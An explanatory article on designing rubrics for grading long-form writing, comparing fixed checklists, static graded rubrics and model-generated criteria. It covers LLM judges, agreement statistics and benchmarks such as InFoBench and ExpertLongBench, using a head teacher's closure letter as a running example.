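# Rubrics for evaluating long-form writing: fixed checklists, static rubrics and criteria generated for each task

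## What a rubric for long-form writing is, and how the kinds differ

A rubric is an explicit set of criteria for judging a piece of work, with a rule for scoring the work against them. Teachers have long marked essays with rubrics, and researchers who build language models now use them to grade the reports, stories, letters and essays that models write. The grader is often a language model too, called a judge. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) traced the spread of model judges through 3,334 conference papers on text generation. Fewer than 1% of the papers used a model judge before 2023. In 2025, 46% used one and 43% asked people to evaluate the texts, but only 16% of that year's papers checked the model judge against human judgments.

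Three familiar kinds of rubric give a judge a standard for grading. A fixed checklist is a list of yes/no items that people write before grading starts. A static rubric is a set of graded scales, also written by people, that applies unchanged to every text of a broad kind. Generated criteria are ones a model writes for each task. Having a model write them is the cheapest way to get criteria that fit the task, but researchers disagree about whether those criteria match what readers want from a text.

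### Grading without an answer key

A hypothetical example shows the difficulty. A head teacher has to write a warm, 900-word letter telling parents that the school's music programme will close, using budget figures that the school supplies. Text A repeats every figure and reaches the decision late. Readers prefer Text B, which states the decision first, uses two of the figures and acknowledges the loss.

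A grader can check some features of these letters against facts, such as their length and the accuracy of their figures, but Text A could pass every such check and still be the worse letter. The head teacher could also write a model letter and measure how closely each text follows it. Older metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE, which Yang and colleagues found still in wide use, do this by counting the words and phrases that a text shares with a reference. But a good letter can open differently, use different figures and share almost no sentences with the model letter.

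Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, had six model judges grade answers to questions from Taiwanese national examinations. Lin measured reliability by the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences among the answers rather than among the judges. It was 0.880 with the full marking scheme, 0.888 with only the official answer, and 0.628 with neither, so the written criteria added nothing measurable once the judges had the official answer as a key. The examination boards publish no official answers for essays, and the judges barely separated the six essay writers, whose scores differed by at most 4% of full marks whether the judges had a 26-level scheme or no guidance. Lin had no human markers, so the essays may have been about equally good. The finding that a key makes criteria redundant cannot apply to the head teacher's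 letter, which has no key.

The simplest alternative is to give the judge the letter and ask for a mark out of ten. If text A gets an eight, the head teacher cannot tell whether the judge rewarded the complete figures, the tone or the fluent sentences. Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured what happens when a judge has to supply its own standard. GPT-4o scored answers to a range of open-ended tasks, five times each. Its average scores correlated with human scores at 0.666 when it had both criteria and a reference answer, and at 0.487 when it had neither. For the weaker Llama 3.1, the correlation dropped from 0.641 to 0.346. GPT-4o's agreement with itself over the five runs hardly changed (0.908 against 0.896), so it was still applying a fairly steady standard, but one further from the human raters'.

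Those are models from 2024, and later evidence suggests that a rubric changes less than this implies. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight judges ranked medical answers once with five explicit criteria and once on overall quality alone. The two rankings agreed on the better answer in 91.5% of pairs, and removing the criteria mostly changed the order of answers that were already close. The study compared judges only with each other, so it cannot show which ranking was closer to readers' judgments. It does suggest that a rubric may matter mainly for close pairs like A and B, two competent letters that differ in what they put first.

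### The parts of a rubric

A rubric consists of criteria, each describing one requirement or quality that the grader scores separately. A criterion can be a requirement, such as "States in the opening paragraph that the programme will close", or a quality, such as "Has a warm tone", which a grader needs more help to score.

Level descriptors give that help by stating what a text must be like to earn a given score on a criterion. Under a Korean essay rubric in *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), a text earns 5 for depth of evidence if it elaborates its evidence in depth and 1 if it presents evidence without depth. For the letter, a 5 for warmth might require that the head teacher name what pupils will lose and address the parents directly, and a 1 might describe a letter that treats the closure as purely administrative. Many education researchers reserve the word "rubric" for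 criteria with such descriptors and would call a yes/no list a checklist. Researchers who study model judges use "rubric" for both.

Yamauchi and colleagues got their highest correlation with human scores when they described only levels 1 and 5 of a five-point scale, though describing all five did almost as well. What the descriptors say may matter more than how many levels have one. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares criteria within the same rubrics and finds that judges come closest to human raters when a descriptor refers to something visible in the text. They do less well when the meaning of a level depends on a convention that the raters share but the rubric leaves out, such as marking learners' essays against other learners' essays. A descriptor like "warmer than most school letters" would have this problem.

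Weights and a scoring rule turn the separate results into a score. A weight is a number for how much a criterion counts. The commonest scoring rule is a weighted average, which Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, a software framework for rubric grading, build from the value v of each criterion (1 for met, 0 for unmet, or a value in between for a graded level) and its weight w:

score = (v₁w₁ + v₂w₂ + … ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … )

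Their version also allows negative weights for faults. These lower the numerator but are left out of the denominator, and the result is kept between 0 and 1.

Changing the weights of a rubric's criteria can change which text scores higher, even when the criteria and the judgments on them stay the same. Suppose the head teacher's rubric has just two yes/no criteria: the letter gives every supplied figure, and the letter states the decision in its opening paragraph. Text A meets only the first and text B only the second. With equal weights, both score 0.5. B wins by 0.67 to 0.33 if the second criterion counts double, and A wins by the same margin if the first does.

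*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point with two answers to a question about getting to a campus. One answer wins by 0.70 to 0.30 under one set of weights and loses by the same margin under another, and the rubric permits both sets. A judge that picks a winner is therefore adding a value judgment of its own. Pan and colleagues tested 400 such conflicts with the trade-off left open, and in 29.8% of them GPT-6.1-sol gave a verdict without stating the extra assumption behind it. A list of criteria without weights or a scoring rule is thus an incomplete rubric, at least for comparing texts with different strengths.

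### Four choices behind three names

The terms "fixed checklist", "static rubric" and "generated criteria" combine four choices that a designer can make separately.

Rubrics differ in who writes the criteria. It can be a person, a model, or a model whose draft an expert corrects. Expert-written criteria are expensive to produce at scale. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites HealthBench, a medical benchmark for which 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria covering 5,000 conversations.

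Rubrics also differ in how widely their criteria apply. "Is well organised" applies to any text, "gives bad news early and explains it" applies to a genre, and "says when music lessons will stop" applies only to a particular letter. A grader can combine general and specific criteria. *R2-Write* (2026), which trains models to revise their own writing, uses criteria specific to each request alongside a rubric for general quality.

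Rubrics also differ in how the grader scores each criterion. Chen and colleagues call a rubric with separately scored dimensions "analytic" and one made of minimal yes/no propositions "atomic"; a "holistic" rubric gives one overall judgment. Scales record more detail than yes/no answers, but judges match the exact level less often. On a set of 100 chatbot conversations, a judge that Rao and Callison-Burch tested matched the reference label 87% of the time on a yes/no criterion for factual accuracy. On four graded criteria, it matched 38% to 58% of the time, though it was within one level in 85% to 93% of cases. Only one criterion in the set was yes/no, so the gap could be due as much to the subject of the criteria as to the format.

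What the writer of the criteria has seen gets the least attention of the four. The writer may have seen only the task. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) describes a baseline in which a model reads only the user's request, sketches what a strong answer would cover, and writes four to seven questions that a grader can check one by one. Given the head teacher's request, such a model might well ask whether the letter uses the supplied figures, and text A would do well on that question.

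The rubric writer may instead work from a reference text. *Judge Like Human Examiners* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) has a model break a reference answer into points and weight each one 3, 2 or 1 by importance. On meeting summaries, scores from these points correlated at 0.58 with a ranking of the responses, compared with 0.30 for a checklist written from the question alone. However, GPT-4o produced that ranking, and the tasks all came with long-form reference answers, so the advantage may be smaller for a letter that could be written well in many ways.

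The rubric's writer may also have read the responses to be graded. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) gives the generator the task and a set of responses, and prompts it for pass/fail criteria that do not repeat any response. A model that has read both letters can notice that they state the decision in different places, but it can also build a criterion around a difference that no parent would care about. *ActReview* (2026), on generating peer reviews, compares this kind of rubric with a fixed one shared by all examples of the task, to find out whether any gain comes from having a rubric at all or from fitting it to the case.

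The table shows the four choices as they are usually made for each kind. Its last row is a type of fixed checklist that is easy to miss if you go by the three names alone.

| Kind | Who writes the criteria | How widely they apply | How the grader scores each | What the writer has seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed checklist for many tasks | People | All tasks or one genre | Yes/no | The general kind of task, perhaps with past examples |
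| Static rubric | Usually people | A broad kind of text | Graded scale | The general kind of text, perhaps with past examples |
| Generated criteria | A model | One task | Yes/no or graded scale | The task; sometimes a reference text or the texts to be graded |
| Hand-written checklist for one task | People | One task | Yes/no | The task; sometimes a reference text |

Generated criteria can use either scoring format. Those in WritingBench, a benchmark of writing tasks, use a ten-point scale. A checklist written by hand for one task is both task-specific and fixed. It is fixed because its items don't change during grading, even if its author's standards shift with reading (called criteria drift). Rao and Callison-Burch use a large example, ResearcherBench, for which experienced AI researchers wrote 931 weighted yes/no criteria, about 14 for each of 65 research questions.

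An experiment that compares a general checklist written by people with criteria a model wrote for each task changes both the author and the breadth of the criteria. If the model's criteria do better, the reason may simply be that they fit the task. A cleaner test of how well a model writes criteria would compare it with people writing criteria for the same task from the same material.

### Measuring agreement with readers

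Researchers compare rubric scores with human judgments, and the same judge can look good or mediocre depending on the measure they choose.

Pairwise agreement is the share of text pairs in which the judge prefers the same text as the human reader. If the two pick the same letter in 80 out of 100 pairs, agreement is 80%, while choosing at random would give about 50%. *RubricBench* (2026), a benchmark for comparing model-written rubrics with human ones, calls its version preference accuracy. The measure suits the head teacher's case because we know that readers prefer B, but it doesn't capture how strongly they prefer it.

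Correlation measures how far two sets of scores rise and fall together, from −1 to 1. If readers give three letters 5, 6 and 7 and a judge gives them 7, 8 and 9, the correlation is a perfect 1, although the judge's score is never the same as the readers'. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025), a review of studies comparing model and human scores, notes that correlation captures association and not exact agreement. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 judges scored Brazilian school essays on a scale of 0 to 1,000. Their correlations with human scores all fell between 0.47 and 0.56, yet the harshest and the most lenient judge were 219 points apart on average. That gap does no harm if the scores are only used to rank letters, but it is a serious problem if letters have to reach a pass mark.

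Chance-corrected agreement asks how much two graders agree beyond what luck would produce. Cohen's kappa, for two graders and a set of categories, is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two graders agree on 80% of yes/no verdicts and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.30/0.50, or 0.6. This correction for chance matters most when one verdict dominates. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) gives an example in which both graders use one label 95% of the time. They would agree 90.5% of the time by chance, so an observed agreement of 90% is slightly worse than chance. Checklists can have the same problem, because a criterion that nearly every letter meets will show high raw agreement even if the judge simply passes every letter. In Rao and Callison-Burch's run of ResearcherBench, two judges gave the same verdict on 78.5% of criteria, and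 kappa was 0.53.

Published agreement percentages do not always convert to kappa so simply. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a standard set of chatbot comparisons, and reports that "85% agreement" there corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48. Chance agreement accounts for only part of that drop, since 85% on an even two-way choice would give a kappa of 0.70. Much of the rest probably comes from ties, which the 85% figure leaves out.

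Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure based on disagreement. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so observed disagreement of 0.2 and chance disagreement of 0.5 give an alpha of 0.6. It handles more than two graders and missing scores, and on a graded scale it can count a one-point difference as less serious than a three-point one. Researchers also use it to compare a judge with itself. Haldar and Hockenmaier ran the model Qwen 3 three times on the same MT-Bench comparisons and got an alpha of 0.563, with the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of cases. A high alpha on this test would still be little evidence of how readers would judge the writing, because a judge that always chose whichever letter came first would repeat itself perfectly. Norman and colleagues found two judges with repeat reliability above 0.95 that also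 clearly favoured one position.

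## Writing a fixed checklist by hand

A checklist is the simplest rubric to write, because an item needs only a question and no scale. The author lists what the text must do, turns the list into yes/no questions, tries them on a few texts and then stops changing them. The basic score is the share of items that the text meets:

score = items met / items that apply

A text that meets 15 of 20 items scores 0.75. Most of the difficulty is in choosing and wording the items.

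### From a requirement to a question

The first items on the checklist come from the request. For the head teacher's letter, they cover length, tone and the budget figures. But requests leave out a lot of what readers need. Parents will want to know when lessons stop and whether their children can keep their loaned instruments, and the head teacher mentioned neither. Someone who knows this kind of letter has to add those items.

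The author then splits any item that combines two or more requirements. "Explains the decision clearly and early" has no right answer for a letter that explains it clearly but late. In *INFOBENCH*, Qin, Song and colleagues (2024) split 500 instructions into 2,250 yes/no questions. One instruction, which became eight questions, requires ten one-sentence hotel reviews, half of them positive and each starting with a customer number, followed by a two-sentence summary. Graders apply the questions strictly, so a response fails the one on length if even a single review runs to two sentences. The last question still combines two requirements, that the summary capture the overall sentiment and that it capture the key points.

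A grader should be able to settle an item by pointing to a passage. Two graders asked "Does the letter name something that pupils will lose?" will both look for a sentence, but if they are asked "Is the letter sympathetic?" they will fall back on their own ideas of sympathy. One of the easier instructions in InFoBench is to create a questionnaire to help hotel guests write reviews, and one checklist item for it is whether the questionnaire is helpful. Qin and colleagues concede that people would struggle to agree on what that means. It also helps if "yes" is always the better answer, so "Does the letter avoid jargon?" is safer than "Does the letter contain jargon?", though either way the grader has to read the whole letter before passing it.

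Some items do not apply to every text, and how the author handles them can change the score a lot. Suppose a checklist for summaries of court cases has 26 items, and only 12 apply to a short case that never reached a settlement. A summary that meets 9 of the 12 scores 0.75 if the other 14 items are left out, 0.35 if they count as failures and 0.88 if they count as met. The author should decide in advance when an item applies, based on the task and not on the text being graded. Otherwise a letter that never mentions refunds might not be graded on the refund item, even though parents have already paid for the term. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025) lets the judge answer "n/a" and skip an item, which leaves this risk open. Its experiments gave mixed results on whether checklists help a judge.

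Before finalizing the list, the author should try it on some good and bad texts, preferably with a second person grading separately. If the two graders disagree about an item, it probably needs rewording. If every text passes an item, the author can usually drop it, unless a failure would be serious, such as giving the wrong closing date. Qin and colleagues had a second expert check each instruction and its questions, and the two experts worked on them until they agreed that the questions were clear and could not be split further.

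After that, the items stay as they are. A head teacher who rewords an item after grading ten letters can no longer compare those ten with the next ten. Correcting a bad item requires grading every letter again.

### One checklist for many texts, or one for each task

A general checklist takes more thought to write, but the author writes it only once. In *CheckEval*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) made checklists for judging any summary or any chatbot reply. They divided broad qualities into parts by hand, because models tended to confuse fluency with coherence. Fluency, for example, became formatting, grammar, completeness and readability. For each part they wrote seed questions, such as whether all the words are spelled correctly. GPT-4o then added related questions (are all the sentences complete?) and narrower ones (are the proper nouns spelled correctly?), and removed questions that overlapped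 or did not fit the quality. The final checklist for summaries had about 25 questions for each quality.

GPT-4o wrote many of the questions, but scores from the human-written ones alone tracked human ratings of summaries almost as well as scores from the full checklists. Averaged over 12 judges, the correlation was 0.48 with GPT-4o's additions and 0.46 without them. Human checkers also found one or two questions per quality that should have been cut, mostly near-duplicates, but removing them did not change the best judge's correlation. At least for short summaries, a modest list of well-chosen questions seems to be enough.

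Lee and colleagues compared their checklists with G-Eval, a widely used method in which the judge rates each quality on a scale. On the summaries, the average correlation with human ratings was about 0.40 for G-Eval and 0.48 for the checklists. Most of that gain came from a few judges that did badly with G-Eval, such as Mistral-Small, which rose from 0.18 to 0.45. The best judge, Mistral-Large, rose only from 0.52 to 0.55. The checklists improved agreement between judges much more than agreement with human raters. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement between judges, rose from 0.09 to 0.48 across all 12 judges and from 0.05 to 0.67 among the three largest open models.

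Each question in InFoBench applies to one instruction. An item about starting every review with a customer number is useless for any other task, but a general checklist would miss that requirement. The easier instructions have 2.7 questions on average and the harder ones 6.3. Qin and colleagues pool all the questions when they score a model, so tasks with longer checklists count for more. A model that meets all three items on one task and four of eight on another scores 7/11, or 0.64, whereas averaging the two tasks' scores would give 0.75.

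People also agree more when they use questions like these. Three experts graded five models' responses to 50 of the instructions, first with a single rating from 1 to 5 and then with the checklists. Qin and colleagues measured how well the experts agreed on which of two responses scored higher. Kappa was 0.28 for the ratings and 0.53 for the checklists, though some of the improvement may come from the experts having already read the responses before using the checklists.

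### ExpertLongBench: one checklist for each kind of document

*EXPERTLONGBENCH* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2025) falls between these two approaches. Its 11 tasks come from nine fields and include summarising civil rights cases, writing clinical notes and drafting the statement of facts for a legal brief. Each task has one checklist of 5 to 41 items, used for all 50 or 100 samples of that task. Experts designed some of the checklists, and the researchers built the others by extending professional protocols.

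The checklist for legal case summaries has 26 items and took about 11 hours to design and refine with legal researchers. Eight items apply to every case:

- the filing date
- the cause of action
- the statute or constitutional provision behind the case
- the remedy sought
- a description of the parties
- the type of counsel
- the judge's full name
- the facts of the case

The other 18 items apply only to some cases. They include the terms of a settlement, how long it lasts, and whether the court appointed a monitor to check that the defendant complies. Many items come with notes on what counts. For instance, if a case rests on the Constitution, the summary should name the clause as well as the amendment.

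For each checklist item, a model extracts the relevant information from the summary, or returns "N/A" if there is none. A model does the same for a reference summary written by legal experts. GPT-4o then compares the two extracts for each item and decides whether each contains the other.

One of the cases concerns people in immigration detention during the Covid pandemic. On the legal basis, the reference lists the Administrative Procedure Act, the First Amendment and the Fifth Amendment's Due Process Clause. A summary that gives only the Due Process Clause is correct but incomplete. It counts towards precision, the share of items on which the reference contains what the summary has. It does not count towards recall, the share on which the summary contains what the reference has. A summary that lists all three and wrongly adds the Eighth Amendment gets the opposite result. The final score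 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The scores are low. Among the first 11 models, Gemini-2.0-Flash had the best average, 26.8 out of 100, and no model reached 8 on the statements of facts. The conference version of *ExpertLongBench* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, and Gemini-2.5-Pro came first with 33.4. Much stronger models have come out since, so these results are better evidence about checklists than about what AI can do now.

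That evidence is most useful for showing the gap between mentioning something and getting it right. In the first round, models produced content, correct or not, for more than 67% of the required items. If the items had only been questions like "Does the summary give a legal basis?", the same models would have looked fairly competent. On one task, summarising companies' environmental and social reports, the models that covered more items tended to have lower F1 scores.

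There are two reasons not to take the low scores entirely at face value. First, the models had only a general prompt, which left out the experts' criteria. When Ruan and colleagues added the checklist to the prompt for the statements of facts, GPT-4o's F1 rose from 6.2 to 32.5 and Gemini-2.0-Flash's from 7.9 to 28.6. Second, for the legal summaries, the researchers picked cases whose human summaries, used as references, covered the most checklist items by GPT-4o's count. A summary that left out some of those items would score badly, though a lawyer might be happy with it.

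### What expert-written items cost

Two larger sets show how much expert work it takes to write separate items for every task. The physicians behind HealthBench, a medical benchmark that OpenAI released in 2025, wrote about 185 criteria each on average. They had practised in 60 countries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) covers open-ended questions like those people give to AI research agents. Three experts worked on its prompts and criteria in turn, and no model wrote or suggested any of the criteria.

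| Set | Who wrote the items | Items | What they cover | Items per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InFoBench | One expert, with a second checking | 2,250 | 500 instructions | 4.5 on average |
| ExpertLongBench | Experts, or researchers extending expert protocols | About 180 | 1,050 samples of 11 tasks | 5 to 41, shared across a task |
| HealthBench | 262 physicians | 48,562 | 5,000 conversations | More than 10 on average, some of them shared |
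| ResearchRubrics | Three experts in turn | 2,593 | 101 prompts | 20 to 43 |

In this table, ExpertLongBench uses a few checklist items for many samples, but its method also needs a reference text for every sample. A skilled lawyer takes more than ten hours to summarise a complex case. Ruan and colleagues could use summaries that a legal archive had already published. Without such an archive, experts would spend their time writing references instead of checklist items.

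HealthBench reuses some items too. *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical benchmarks that includes HealthBench, describes a subset of 3,671 conversations that uses 34 shared criteria. Several physicians validated these criteria, which cover critical behaviour such as sending someone to emergency care. *Medmarks* also reports that frontier models score below 32% on 1,000 conversations chosen for their difficulty. The builders chose those conversations in 2025, so the figure is a poor guide to the models of late 2026.

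Once the checklist is written, a model can apply it cheaply. The three InFoBench experts spent a combined 24 hours grading 250 responses, at a cost of $1,416. GPT-4 graded them in an hour for $19.40 and matched the experts' majority answer 89% of the time. Lee and colleagues paid $22 to grade 1,600 summaries with GPT-4o, and $1.30 with its smaller version. Long checklists are much harder for people to apply. In one of Lee and colleagues' checks, each person answered about 10,000 questions to grade 100 summaries on relevance alone.

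### Where yes/no items fail

A checklist also lets anyone see where a score came from. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, a chatbot reply met seven of eight items for naturalness, failing only the one on whether every sentence related to the topic. G-Eval gave the same reply 2 out of 5 with no explanation. Human raters gave it full marks, so the checklist score was also closer to theirs.

But a score that is easy to trace can still miss what readers care about. Suppose the head teacher grades the two letters with six items written for any letter announcing a school's decision.

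| Item | Text A | Text B |
|---|---|---|
| Is the letter within 10% of the requested length? | Yes | Yes |
| Does the first paragraph state the decision? | No | Yes |
| Does the letter give a reason for the decision? | Yes | Yes |
| Does the letter include every figure supplied? | Yes | No |
| Does the letter express regret? | Yes | Yes |
| Is the letter free of spelling and grammar errors? | Yes | Yes |
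| **Items met** | **5 of 6** | **5 of 6** |

The letters get the same score, although readers prefer B. Giving some items more weight or making one compulsory could break the tie, but weights would not fix the problems with the items themselves.

Both letters pass four of the six items, as almost any competent letter would, so those items raise the scores without distinguishing the letters. The InFoBench results show a similar effect. On the easier instructions, which have two or three items each, GPT-4 scored 90.1% and the much weaker Vicuna-13B scored 86.1%. On the harder instructions, which have more, and more varied, items, they scored 89.1% and 75.0%.

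The item on regret checks only whether the text expresses it. Text A might pass with "We regret any inconvenience", while text B might pass with a paragraph on the spring concert and the two teachers who are leaving. A grader who can answer only "yes" or "no" must score them equally on this item. ExpertLongBench avoids some of this problem by comparing content with a reference, but that works better for a filing date than for an expression of regret.

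A writer who knows the items can also satisfy them literally. If text A's author only adds "The music programme will close" to the first paragraph, A meets all six items and beats B. Parents would find the new version a little better because they would no longer have to hunt for the decision, but many would still prefer B. The models that Ruan and colleagues showed the checklist probably improved more genuinely than this, because they still had to match the content of the reference. Their improvement still shows how much a score can depend on whether the writer has seen the items.

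Narrower items help with some of this. "Does the letter name something that pupils will lose?" would separate A from B, and a stock phrase would not meet it. But some qualities do not divide into items. A letter can name what pupils will lose, thank the teachers and address the parents directly, and still read as cold, because warmth also depends on proportion, order and word choice throughout. Lee and colleagues had three people answer their checklist for 20 summaries, and the totals correlated at 0.69 with other people's ratings of the same summaries on a scale. Different raters would never agree perfectly, so the checklist does not account for the whole gap between 0.69 and a perfect correlation.

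Length makes the problem worse. Lee and colleagues tested short texts, and they warn that a yes/no answer is a poor fit for longer texts, because the first half may be clear and coherent and the second half muddled. A grader answering "Is the letter well organised?" has to pass or fail all 900 words at once.

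## Writing a static rubric with graded scales

If a letter is clear for half its length and muddled for the rest, a graded scale lets the grader give its organisation a 3 out of 5 instead of a pass or fail. But the rubric's writer has to describe what a 3 looks like, and in a static rubric that description also has to work for other texts, such as short stories and company reports. Teachers and examination boards dealt with this problem long before people used language models to grade essays.

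### Holistic, analytic and primary-trait scoring

Markers of student essays use both holistic scoring, which gives one mark to the whole essay, and analytic scoring, which gives a mark for each dimension. Mroczkowski (2026), in *Approaches and considerations for the assessment of writing*, a literature review for Scotland's qualifications body, notes that holistic marking can be quicker. But a single mark doesn't show learners what to improve, and markers may not agree well on it.

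Analytic scales don't remove the disagreement either. The Writing Assessment Measure for schools in England and Wales, which Mroczkowski describes, has scales for the development of ideas, vocabulary, sentence structure and technical matters such as spelling. Its scores were reliable overall but less consistent for the development of ideas, the dimension many readers would care about most. This was probably because markers understood the criteria differently.

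Richard Lloyd-Jones and colleagues developed primary-trait scoring in the 1970s for a national assessment of American pupils. It measures how well a text does the main thing its task calls for. If the task is to persuade a landlord to fix the heating, markers score how well the text would persuade that landlord. Every new task needs its own rubric, which makes the method similar to generated criteria, except that a person writes the rubric.

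*The Use of Scoring Rubrics* (Jonsson and Svingby, 2007) reviewed 75 studies and concluded that rubrics can make scoring more reliable, especially if they are analytic and topic-specific and come with sample texts or training for markers. It also concluded that a rubric alone does not make scores valid, because markers can agree closely while judging the wrong thing. These conclusions are based on human markers. Experiments with model judges have given conflicting results on whether task-specific criteria help.

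### From dimensions to a working scale

Writing a static rubric starts with choosing a few dimensions, usually four to six. If two dimensions nearly always get the same score, they probably measure the same quality. A missing dimension is harder to notice. Mroczkowski reviews a study of 115 American children's stories in which markers tended to reward correct grammar and spelling and overlook individual voice. If a rubric had no scale for voice, markers would have to leave it out of the score.

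The author then writes the level descriptors, starting with the top and bottom of each scale. A descriptor such as "Excellent organisation" only repeats the score in words. For the head teacher's letter, a better descriptor for a 5 would be "A parent who reads only the first paragraph learns the decision", and one for a 3 might be "The information is in a sensible order, but the parent has to look for the decision". Neither would suit a short story. A descriptor that covers both kinds of text, such as "The order helps the reader", leaves the grader to decide what counts as help. The more kinds of text a static rubric covers, the vaguer its descriptors get.

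Sample texts can make up for some of the vagueness in the scale. The author attaches one or two to each level, with a note explaining the score, so that a grader can see how warm a letter should be to earn a 4 for tone. The samples should cover different subjects, or graders may start rewarding letters for resembling them. A few borderline cases are more useful than a perfect letter and a terrible one.

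Human graders then practise by scoring the same dozen texts separately. They discuss any scores more than a point apart, fix the descriptors that caused the disagreements and try again with new texts. With a model judge, the author can instead put the scored texts in its prompt or adjust its scores to match human ones.

Finally, the author measures agreement on texts that the graders haven't practised on, for each dimension as well as for the total. If one grader gives a letter 5 for content and 3 for tone and another gives it 3 and 5, their totals match even though they disagree on both dimensions. It also helps to compare individual graders. In *HelloBench*, a benchmark of long writing tasks (Que, Duan and colleagues, 2024), five students scored model responses, and the correlations between pairs of students ranged from 0.47 to 0.89. The three lowest all involved the same student, which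 suggests that one grader needs more practice. Low agreement among all five would suggest a problem with the descriptors.

### One rubric for all writing, or one for each genre

LongBench-Write, a benchmark that Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *LongWriter*, built to test long outputs, uses one rubric for everything. Its 120 requests, half in Chinese and half in English, include stories, academic papers, news reports and forum posts. GPT-4o scores each response from 1 to 5 on six dimensions:

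- relevance
- accuracy
- coherence
- clarity
- breadth and depth
- reading experience

The quality score is the plain average of the six dimension scores, and a formula scores length separately. The rubric describes only the two ends of each scale, so the judge has to work out the three levels in between. Coherence, for example, runs from a clear structure with smooth connections to a disorganised structure. *On Stable Long-Form Generation* (2026) uses the same six dimensions with the same descriptions, so the rubric is still in use.

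Some of its dimensions overlap. Being easy to understand counts towards both clarity and reading experience, and richness of detail counts towards clarity as well as breadth and depth. A short, plain letter could therefore lose marks twice for leaving out detail that its readers don't need.

HelloBench has a separate rubric for most types of task. For each one, Que and colleagues collected criteria from earlier research and asked five experts to look at the tasks and name the three to five criteria they considered most important. After merging similar criteria, they had ten people vote and generally kept the top four to six. GPT-4o expanded these into yes/no questions, but the grader answers each on a five-level scale (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1).

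The votes suggest that a rubric should be tailored to the form of the writing more than to its subject. Questions about sport, food and science ended up with the same criteria, because few voters chose subject-specific ones. But a script has to describe scenes and characters' actions, while an argumentative essay has to make an argument the reader can't refute.

Longform Writing Bench, by Samuel Paech, is a rubric for fiction, with 16 criteria scored from 0 to 20. Nine are merits:

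- believable character actions
- nuanced characters
- pacing
- world building
- compelling plot
- emotionally engaging
- coherent
- well-earned lightness or darkness
- faithful to the writing prompt

The other seven are faults, for which a lower score is better:

- weak dialogue
- telling instead of showing
- unsurprising or uncreative
- amateurish
- purple prose
- forced poetry or metaphor
- unearned transformations

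To combine the two groups, the fault scores have to be turned round, so a 3 for purple prose becomes 17.

Fault scales can pick up differences that merit scales miss. *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026) used these criteria to grade stories of about 42,000 words by AI writers with different memory systems. With scores converted to a 100-point scale, stories written with two of the systems, Graphiti and StructMem, had similar averages on the nine merits (87.9 and 89.0) but differed more on the seven faults (67.7 and 84.3).

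But most of the overall gap between the two systems came from one of the five story openings. Graphiti's stories from that opening averaged 54.5 over all 16 criteria, compared with about 85 for each of the other four openings. Those stories may really have been overwritten, but a judge that scored the reversed scales in the wrong direction could produce similar numbers. Anyone who uses reversed scales should therefore check some of the scores by hand.

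The head teacher's two letters show what can go wrong with a rubric meant for all writing. Suppose a judge scores them on four dimensions, each on a five-point scale.

| Dimension | Text A | Text B | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 5 | 3 | A gives every figure and B gives two |
| Organisation | 4 | 5 | A builds up to the decision and B opens with it |
| Tone | 3 | 4 | A is polite and B acknowledges the loss |
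| Language | 5 | 4 | A's sentences are more polished |
| **Total** | **17** | **16** | |

Text A wins, although readers prefer B. The judge noticed B's strengths, but the content scale rewards the amount of information. A's two-point lead on content cancels out B's better organisation and tone, and A's more polished sentences decide the result. In a rubric for letters that announce bad news, a 5 for content might mean "answers the reader's likely questions without burying them in figures". With that descriptor, B might get a 5 and A a 4, and B would win by 18 to 16. Even this rubric would have no criterion for whether the letter explains what happens to the loaned instruments.

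### How a model judge distorts the scale

Model judges often use only part of a scale. When Bai and colleagues tested GPT-4o on LongBench-Write, with GPT-4o also as the judge, its scores averaged 99.2 out of 100 for relevance, 97.9 for accuracy and 78.1 for breadth and depth. Nearly every response must have got a 5 for relevance, even though the judge had instructions to be as strict as possible. A dimension on which every text gets a 5 cannot affect their order, so the six dimensions don't affect the ranking equally even though they have equal weights.

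Que and colleagues tried to prevent this with strict wording. For example, a response to an open-ended question fails the factual item if it contains even a minor error. The scores still bunched together, with 22 of the 23 models averaging between 0.75 and 0.87 on the original scale from 0 to 1. HelloBench rescales these scores so that 0.75 becomes 0 and 1 becomes 100. This makes the differences easier to see, but it doesn't make the judge better at telling two texts apart.

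Bunched scores don't always mean that the judge is bad. When people rated summaries by seven of the models on a scale from 0 to 10, the models' averages fell between 7.3 and 7.9. The averages of GPT-4o's direct ratings had a wider range, from 6.8 to 8.0, but ranked the models differently. GPT-4o gave Mistral-Large, the human raters' favourite, the second-lowest average, and its own smaller version the highest. Across individual summaries, its direct ratings correlated with human ratings at only 0.08. When GPT-4o scored the separate items and Que and colleagues averaged those scores, the correlation rose to 0.26, which is still weak.

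A judge may also score its general impression of a text instead of applying each descriptor closely. Text A's fluent sentences might earn it a high score for organisation as well as language, even though the parent still has to search for the decision. One remedy is to require the judge to explain why each score is not one level higher or lower. This forces it to compare the text with the neighbouring descriptors, though it can still invent a reason after choosing the score.

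### Tying scores to quoted evidence

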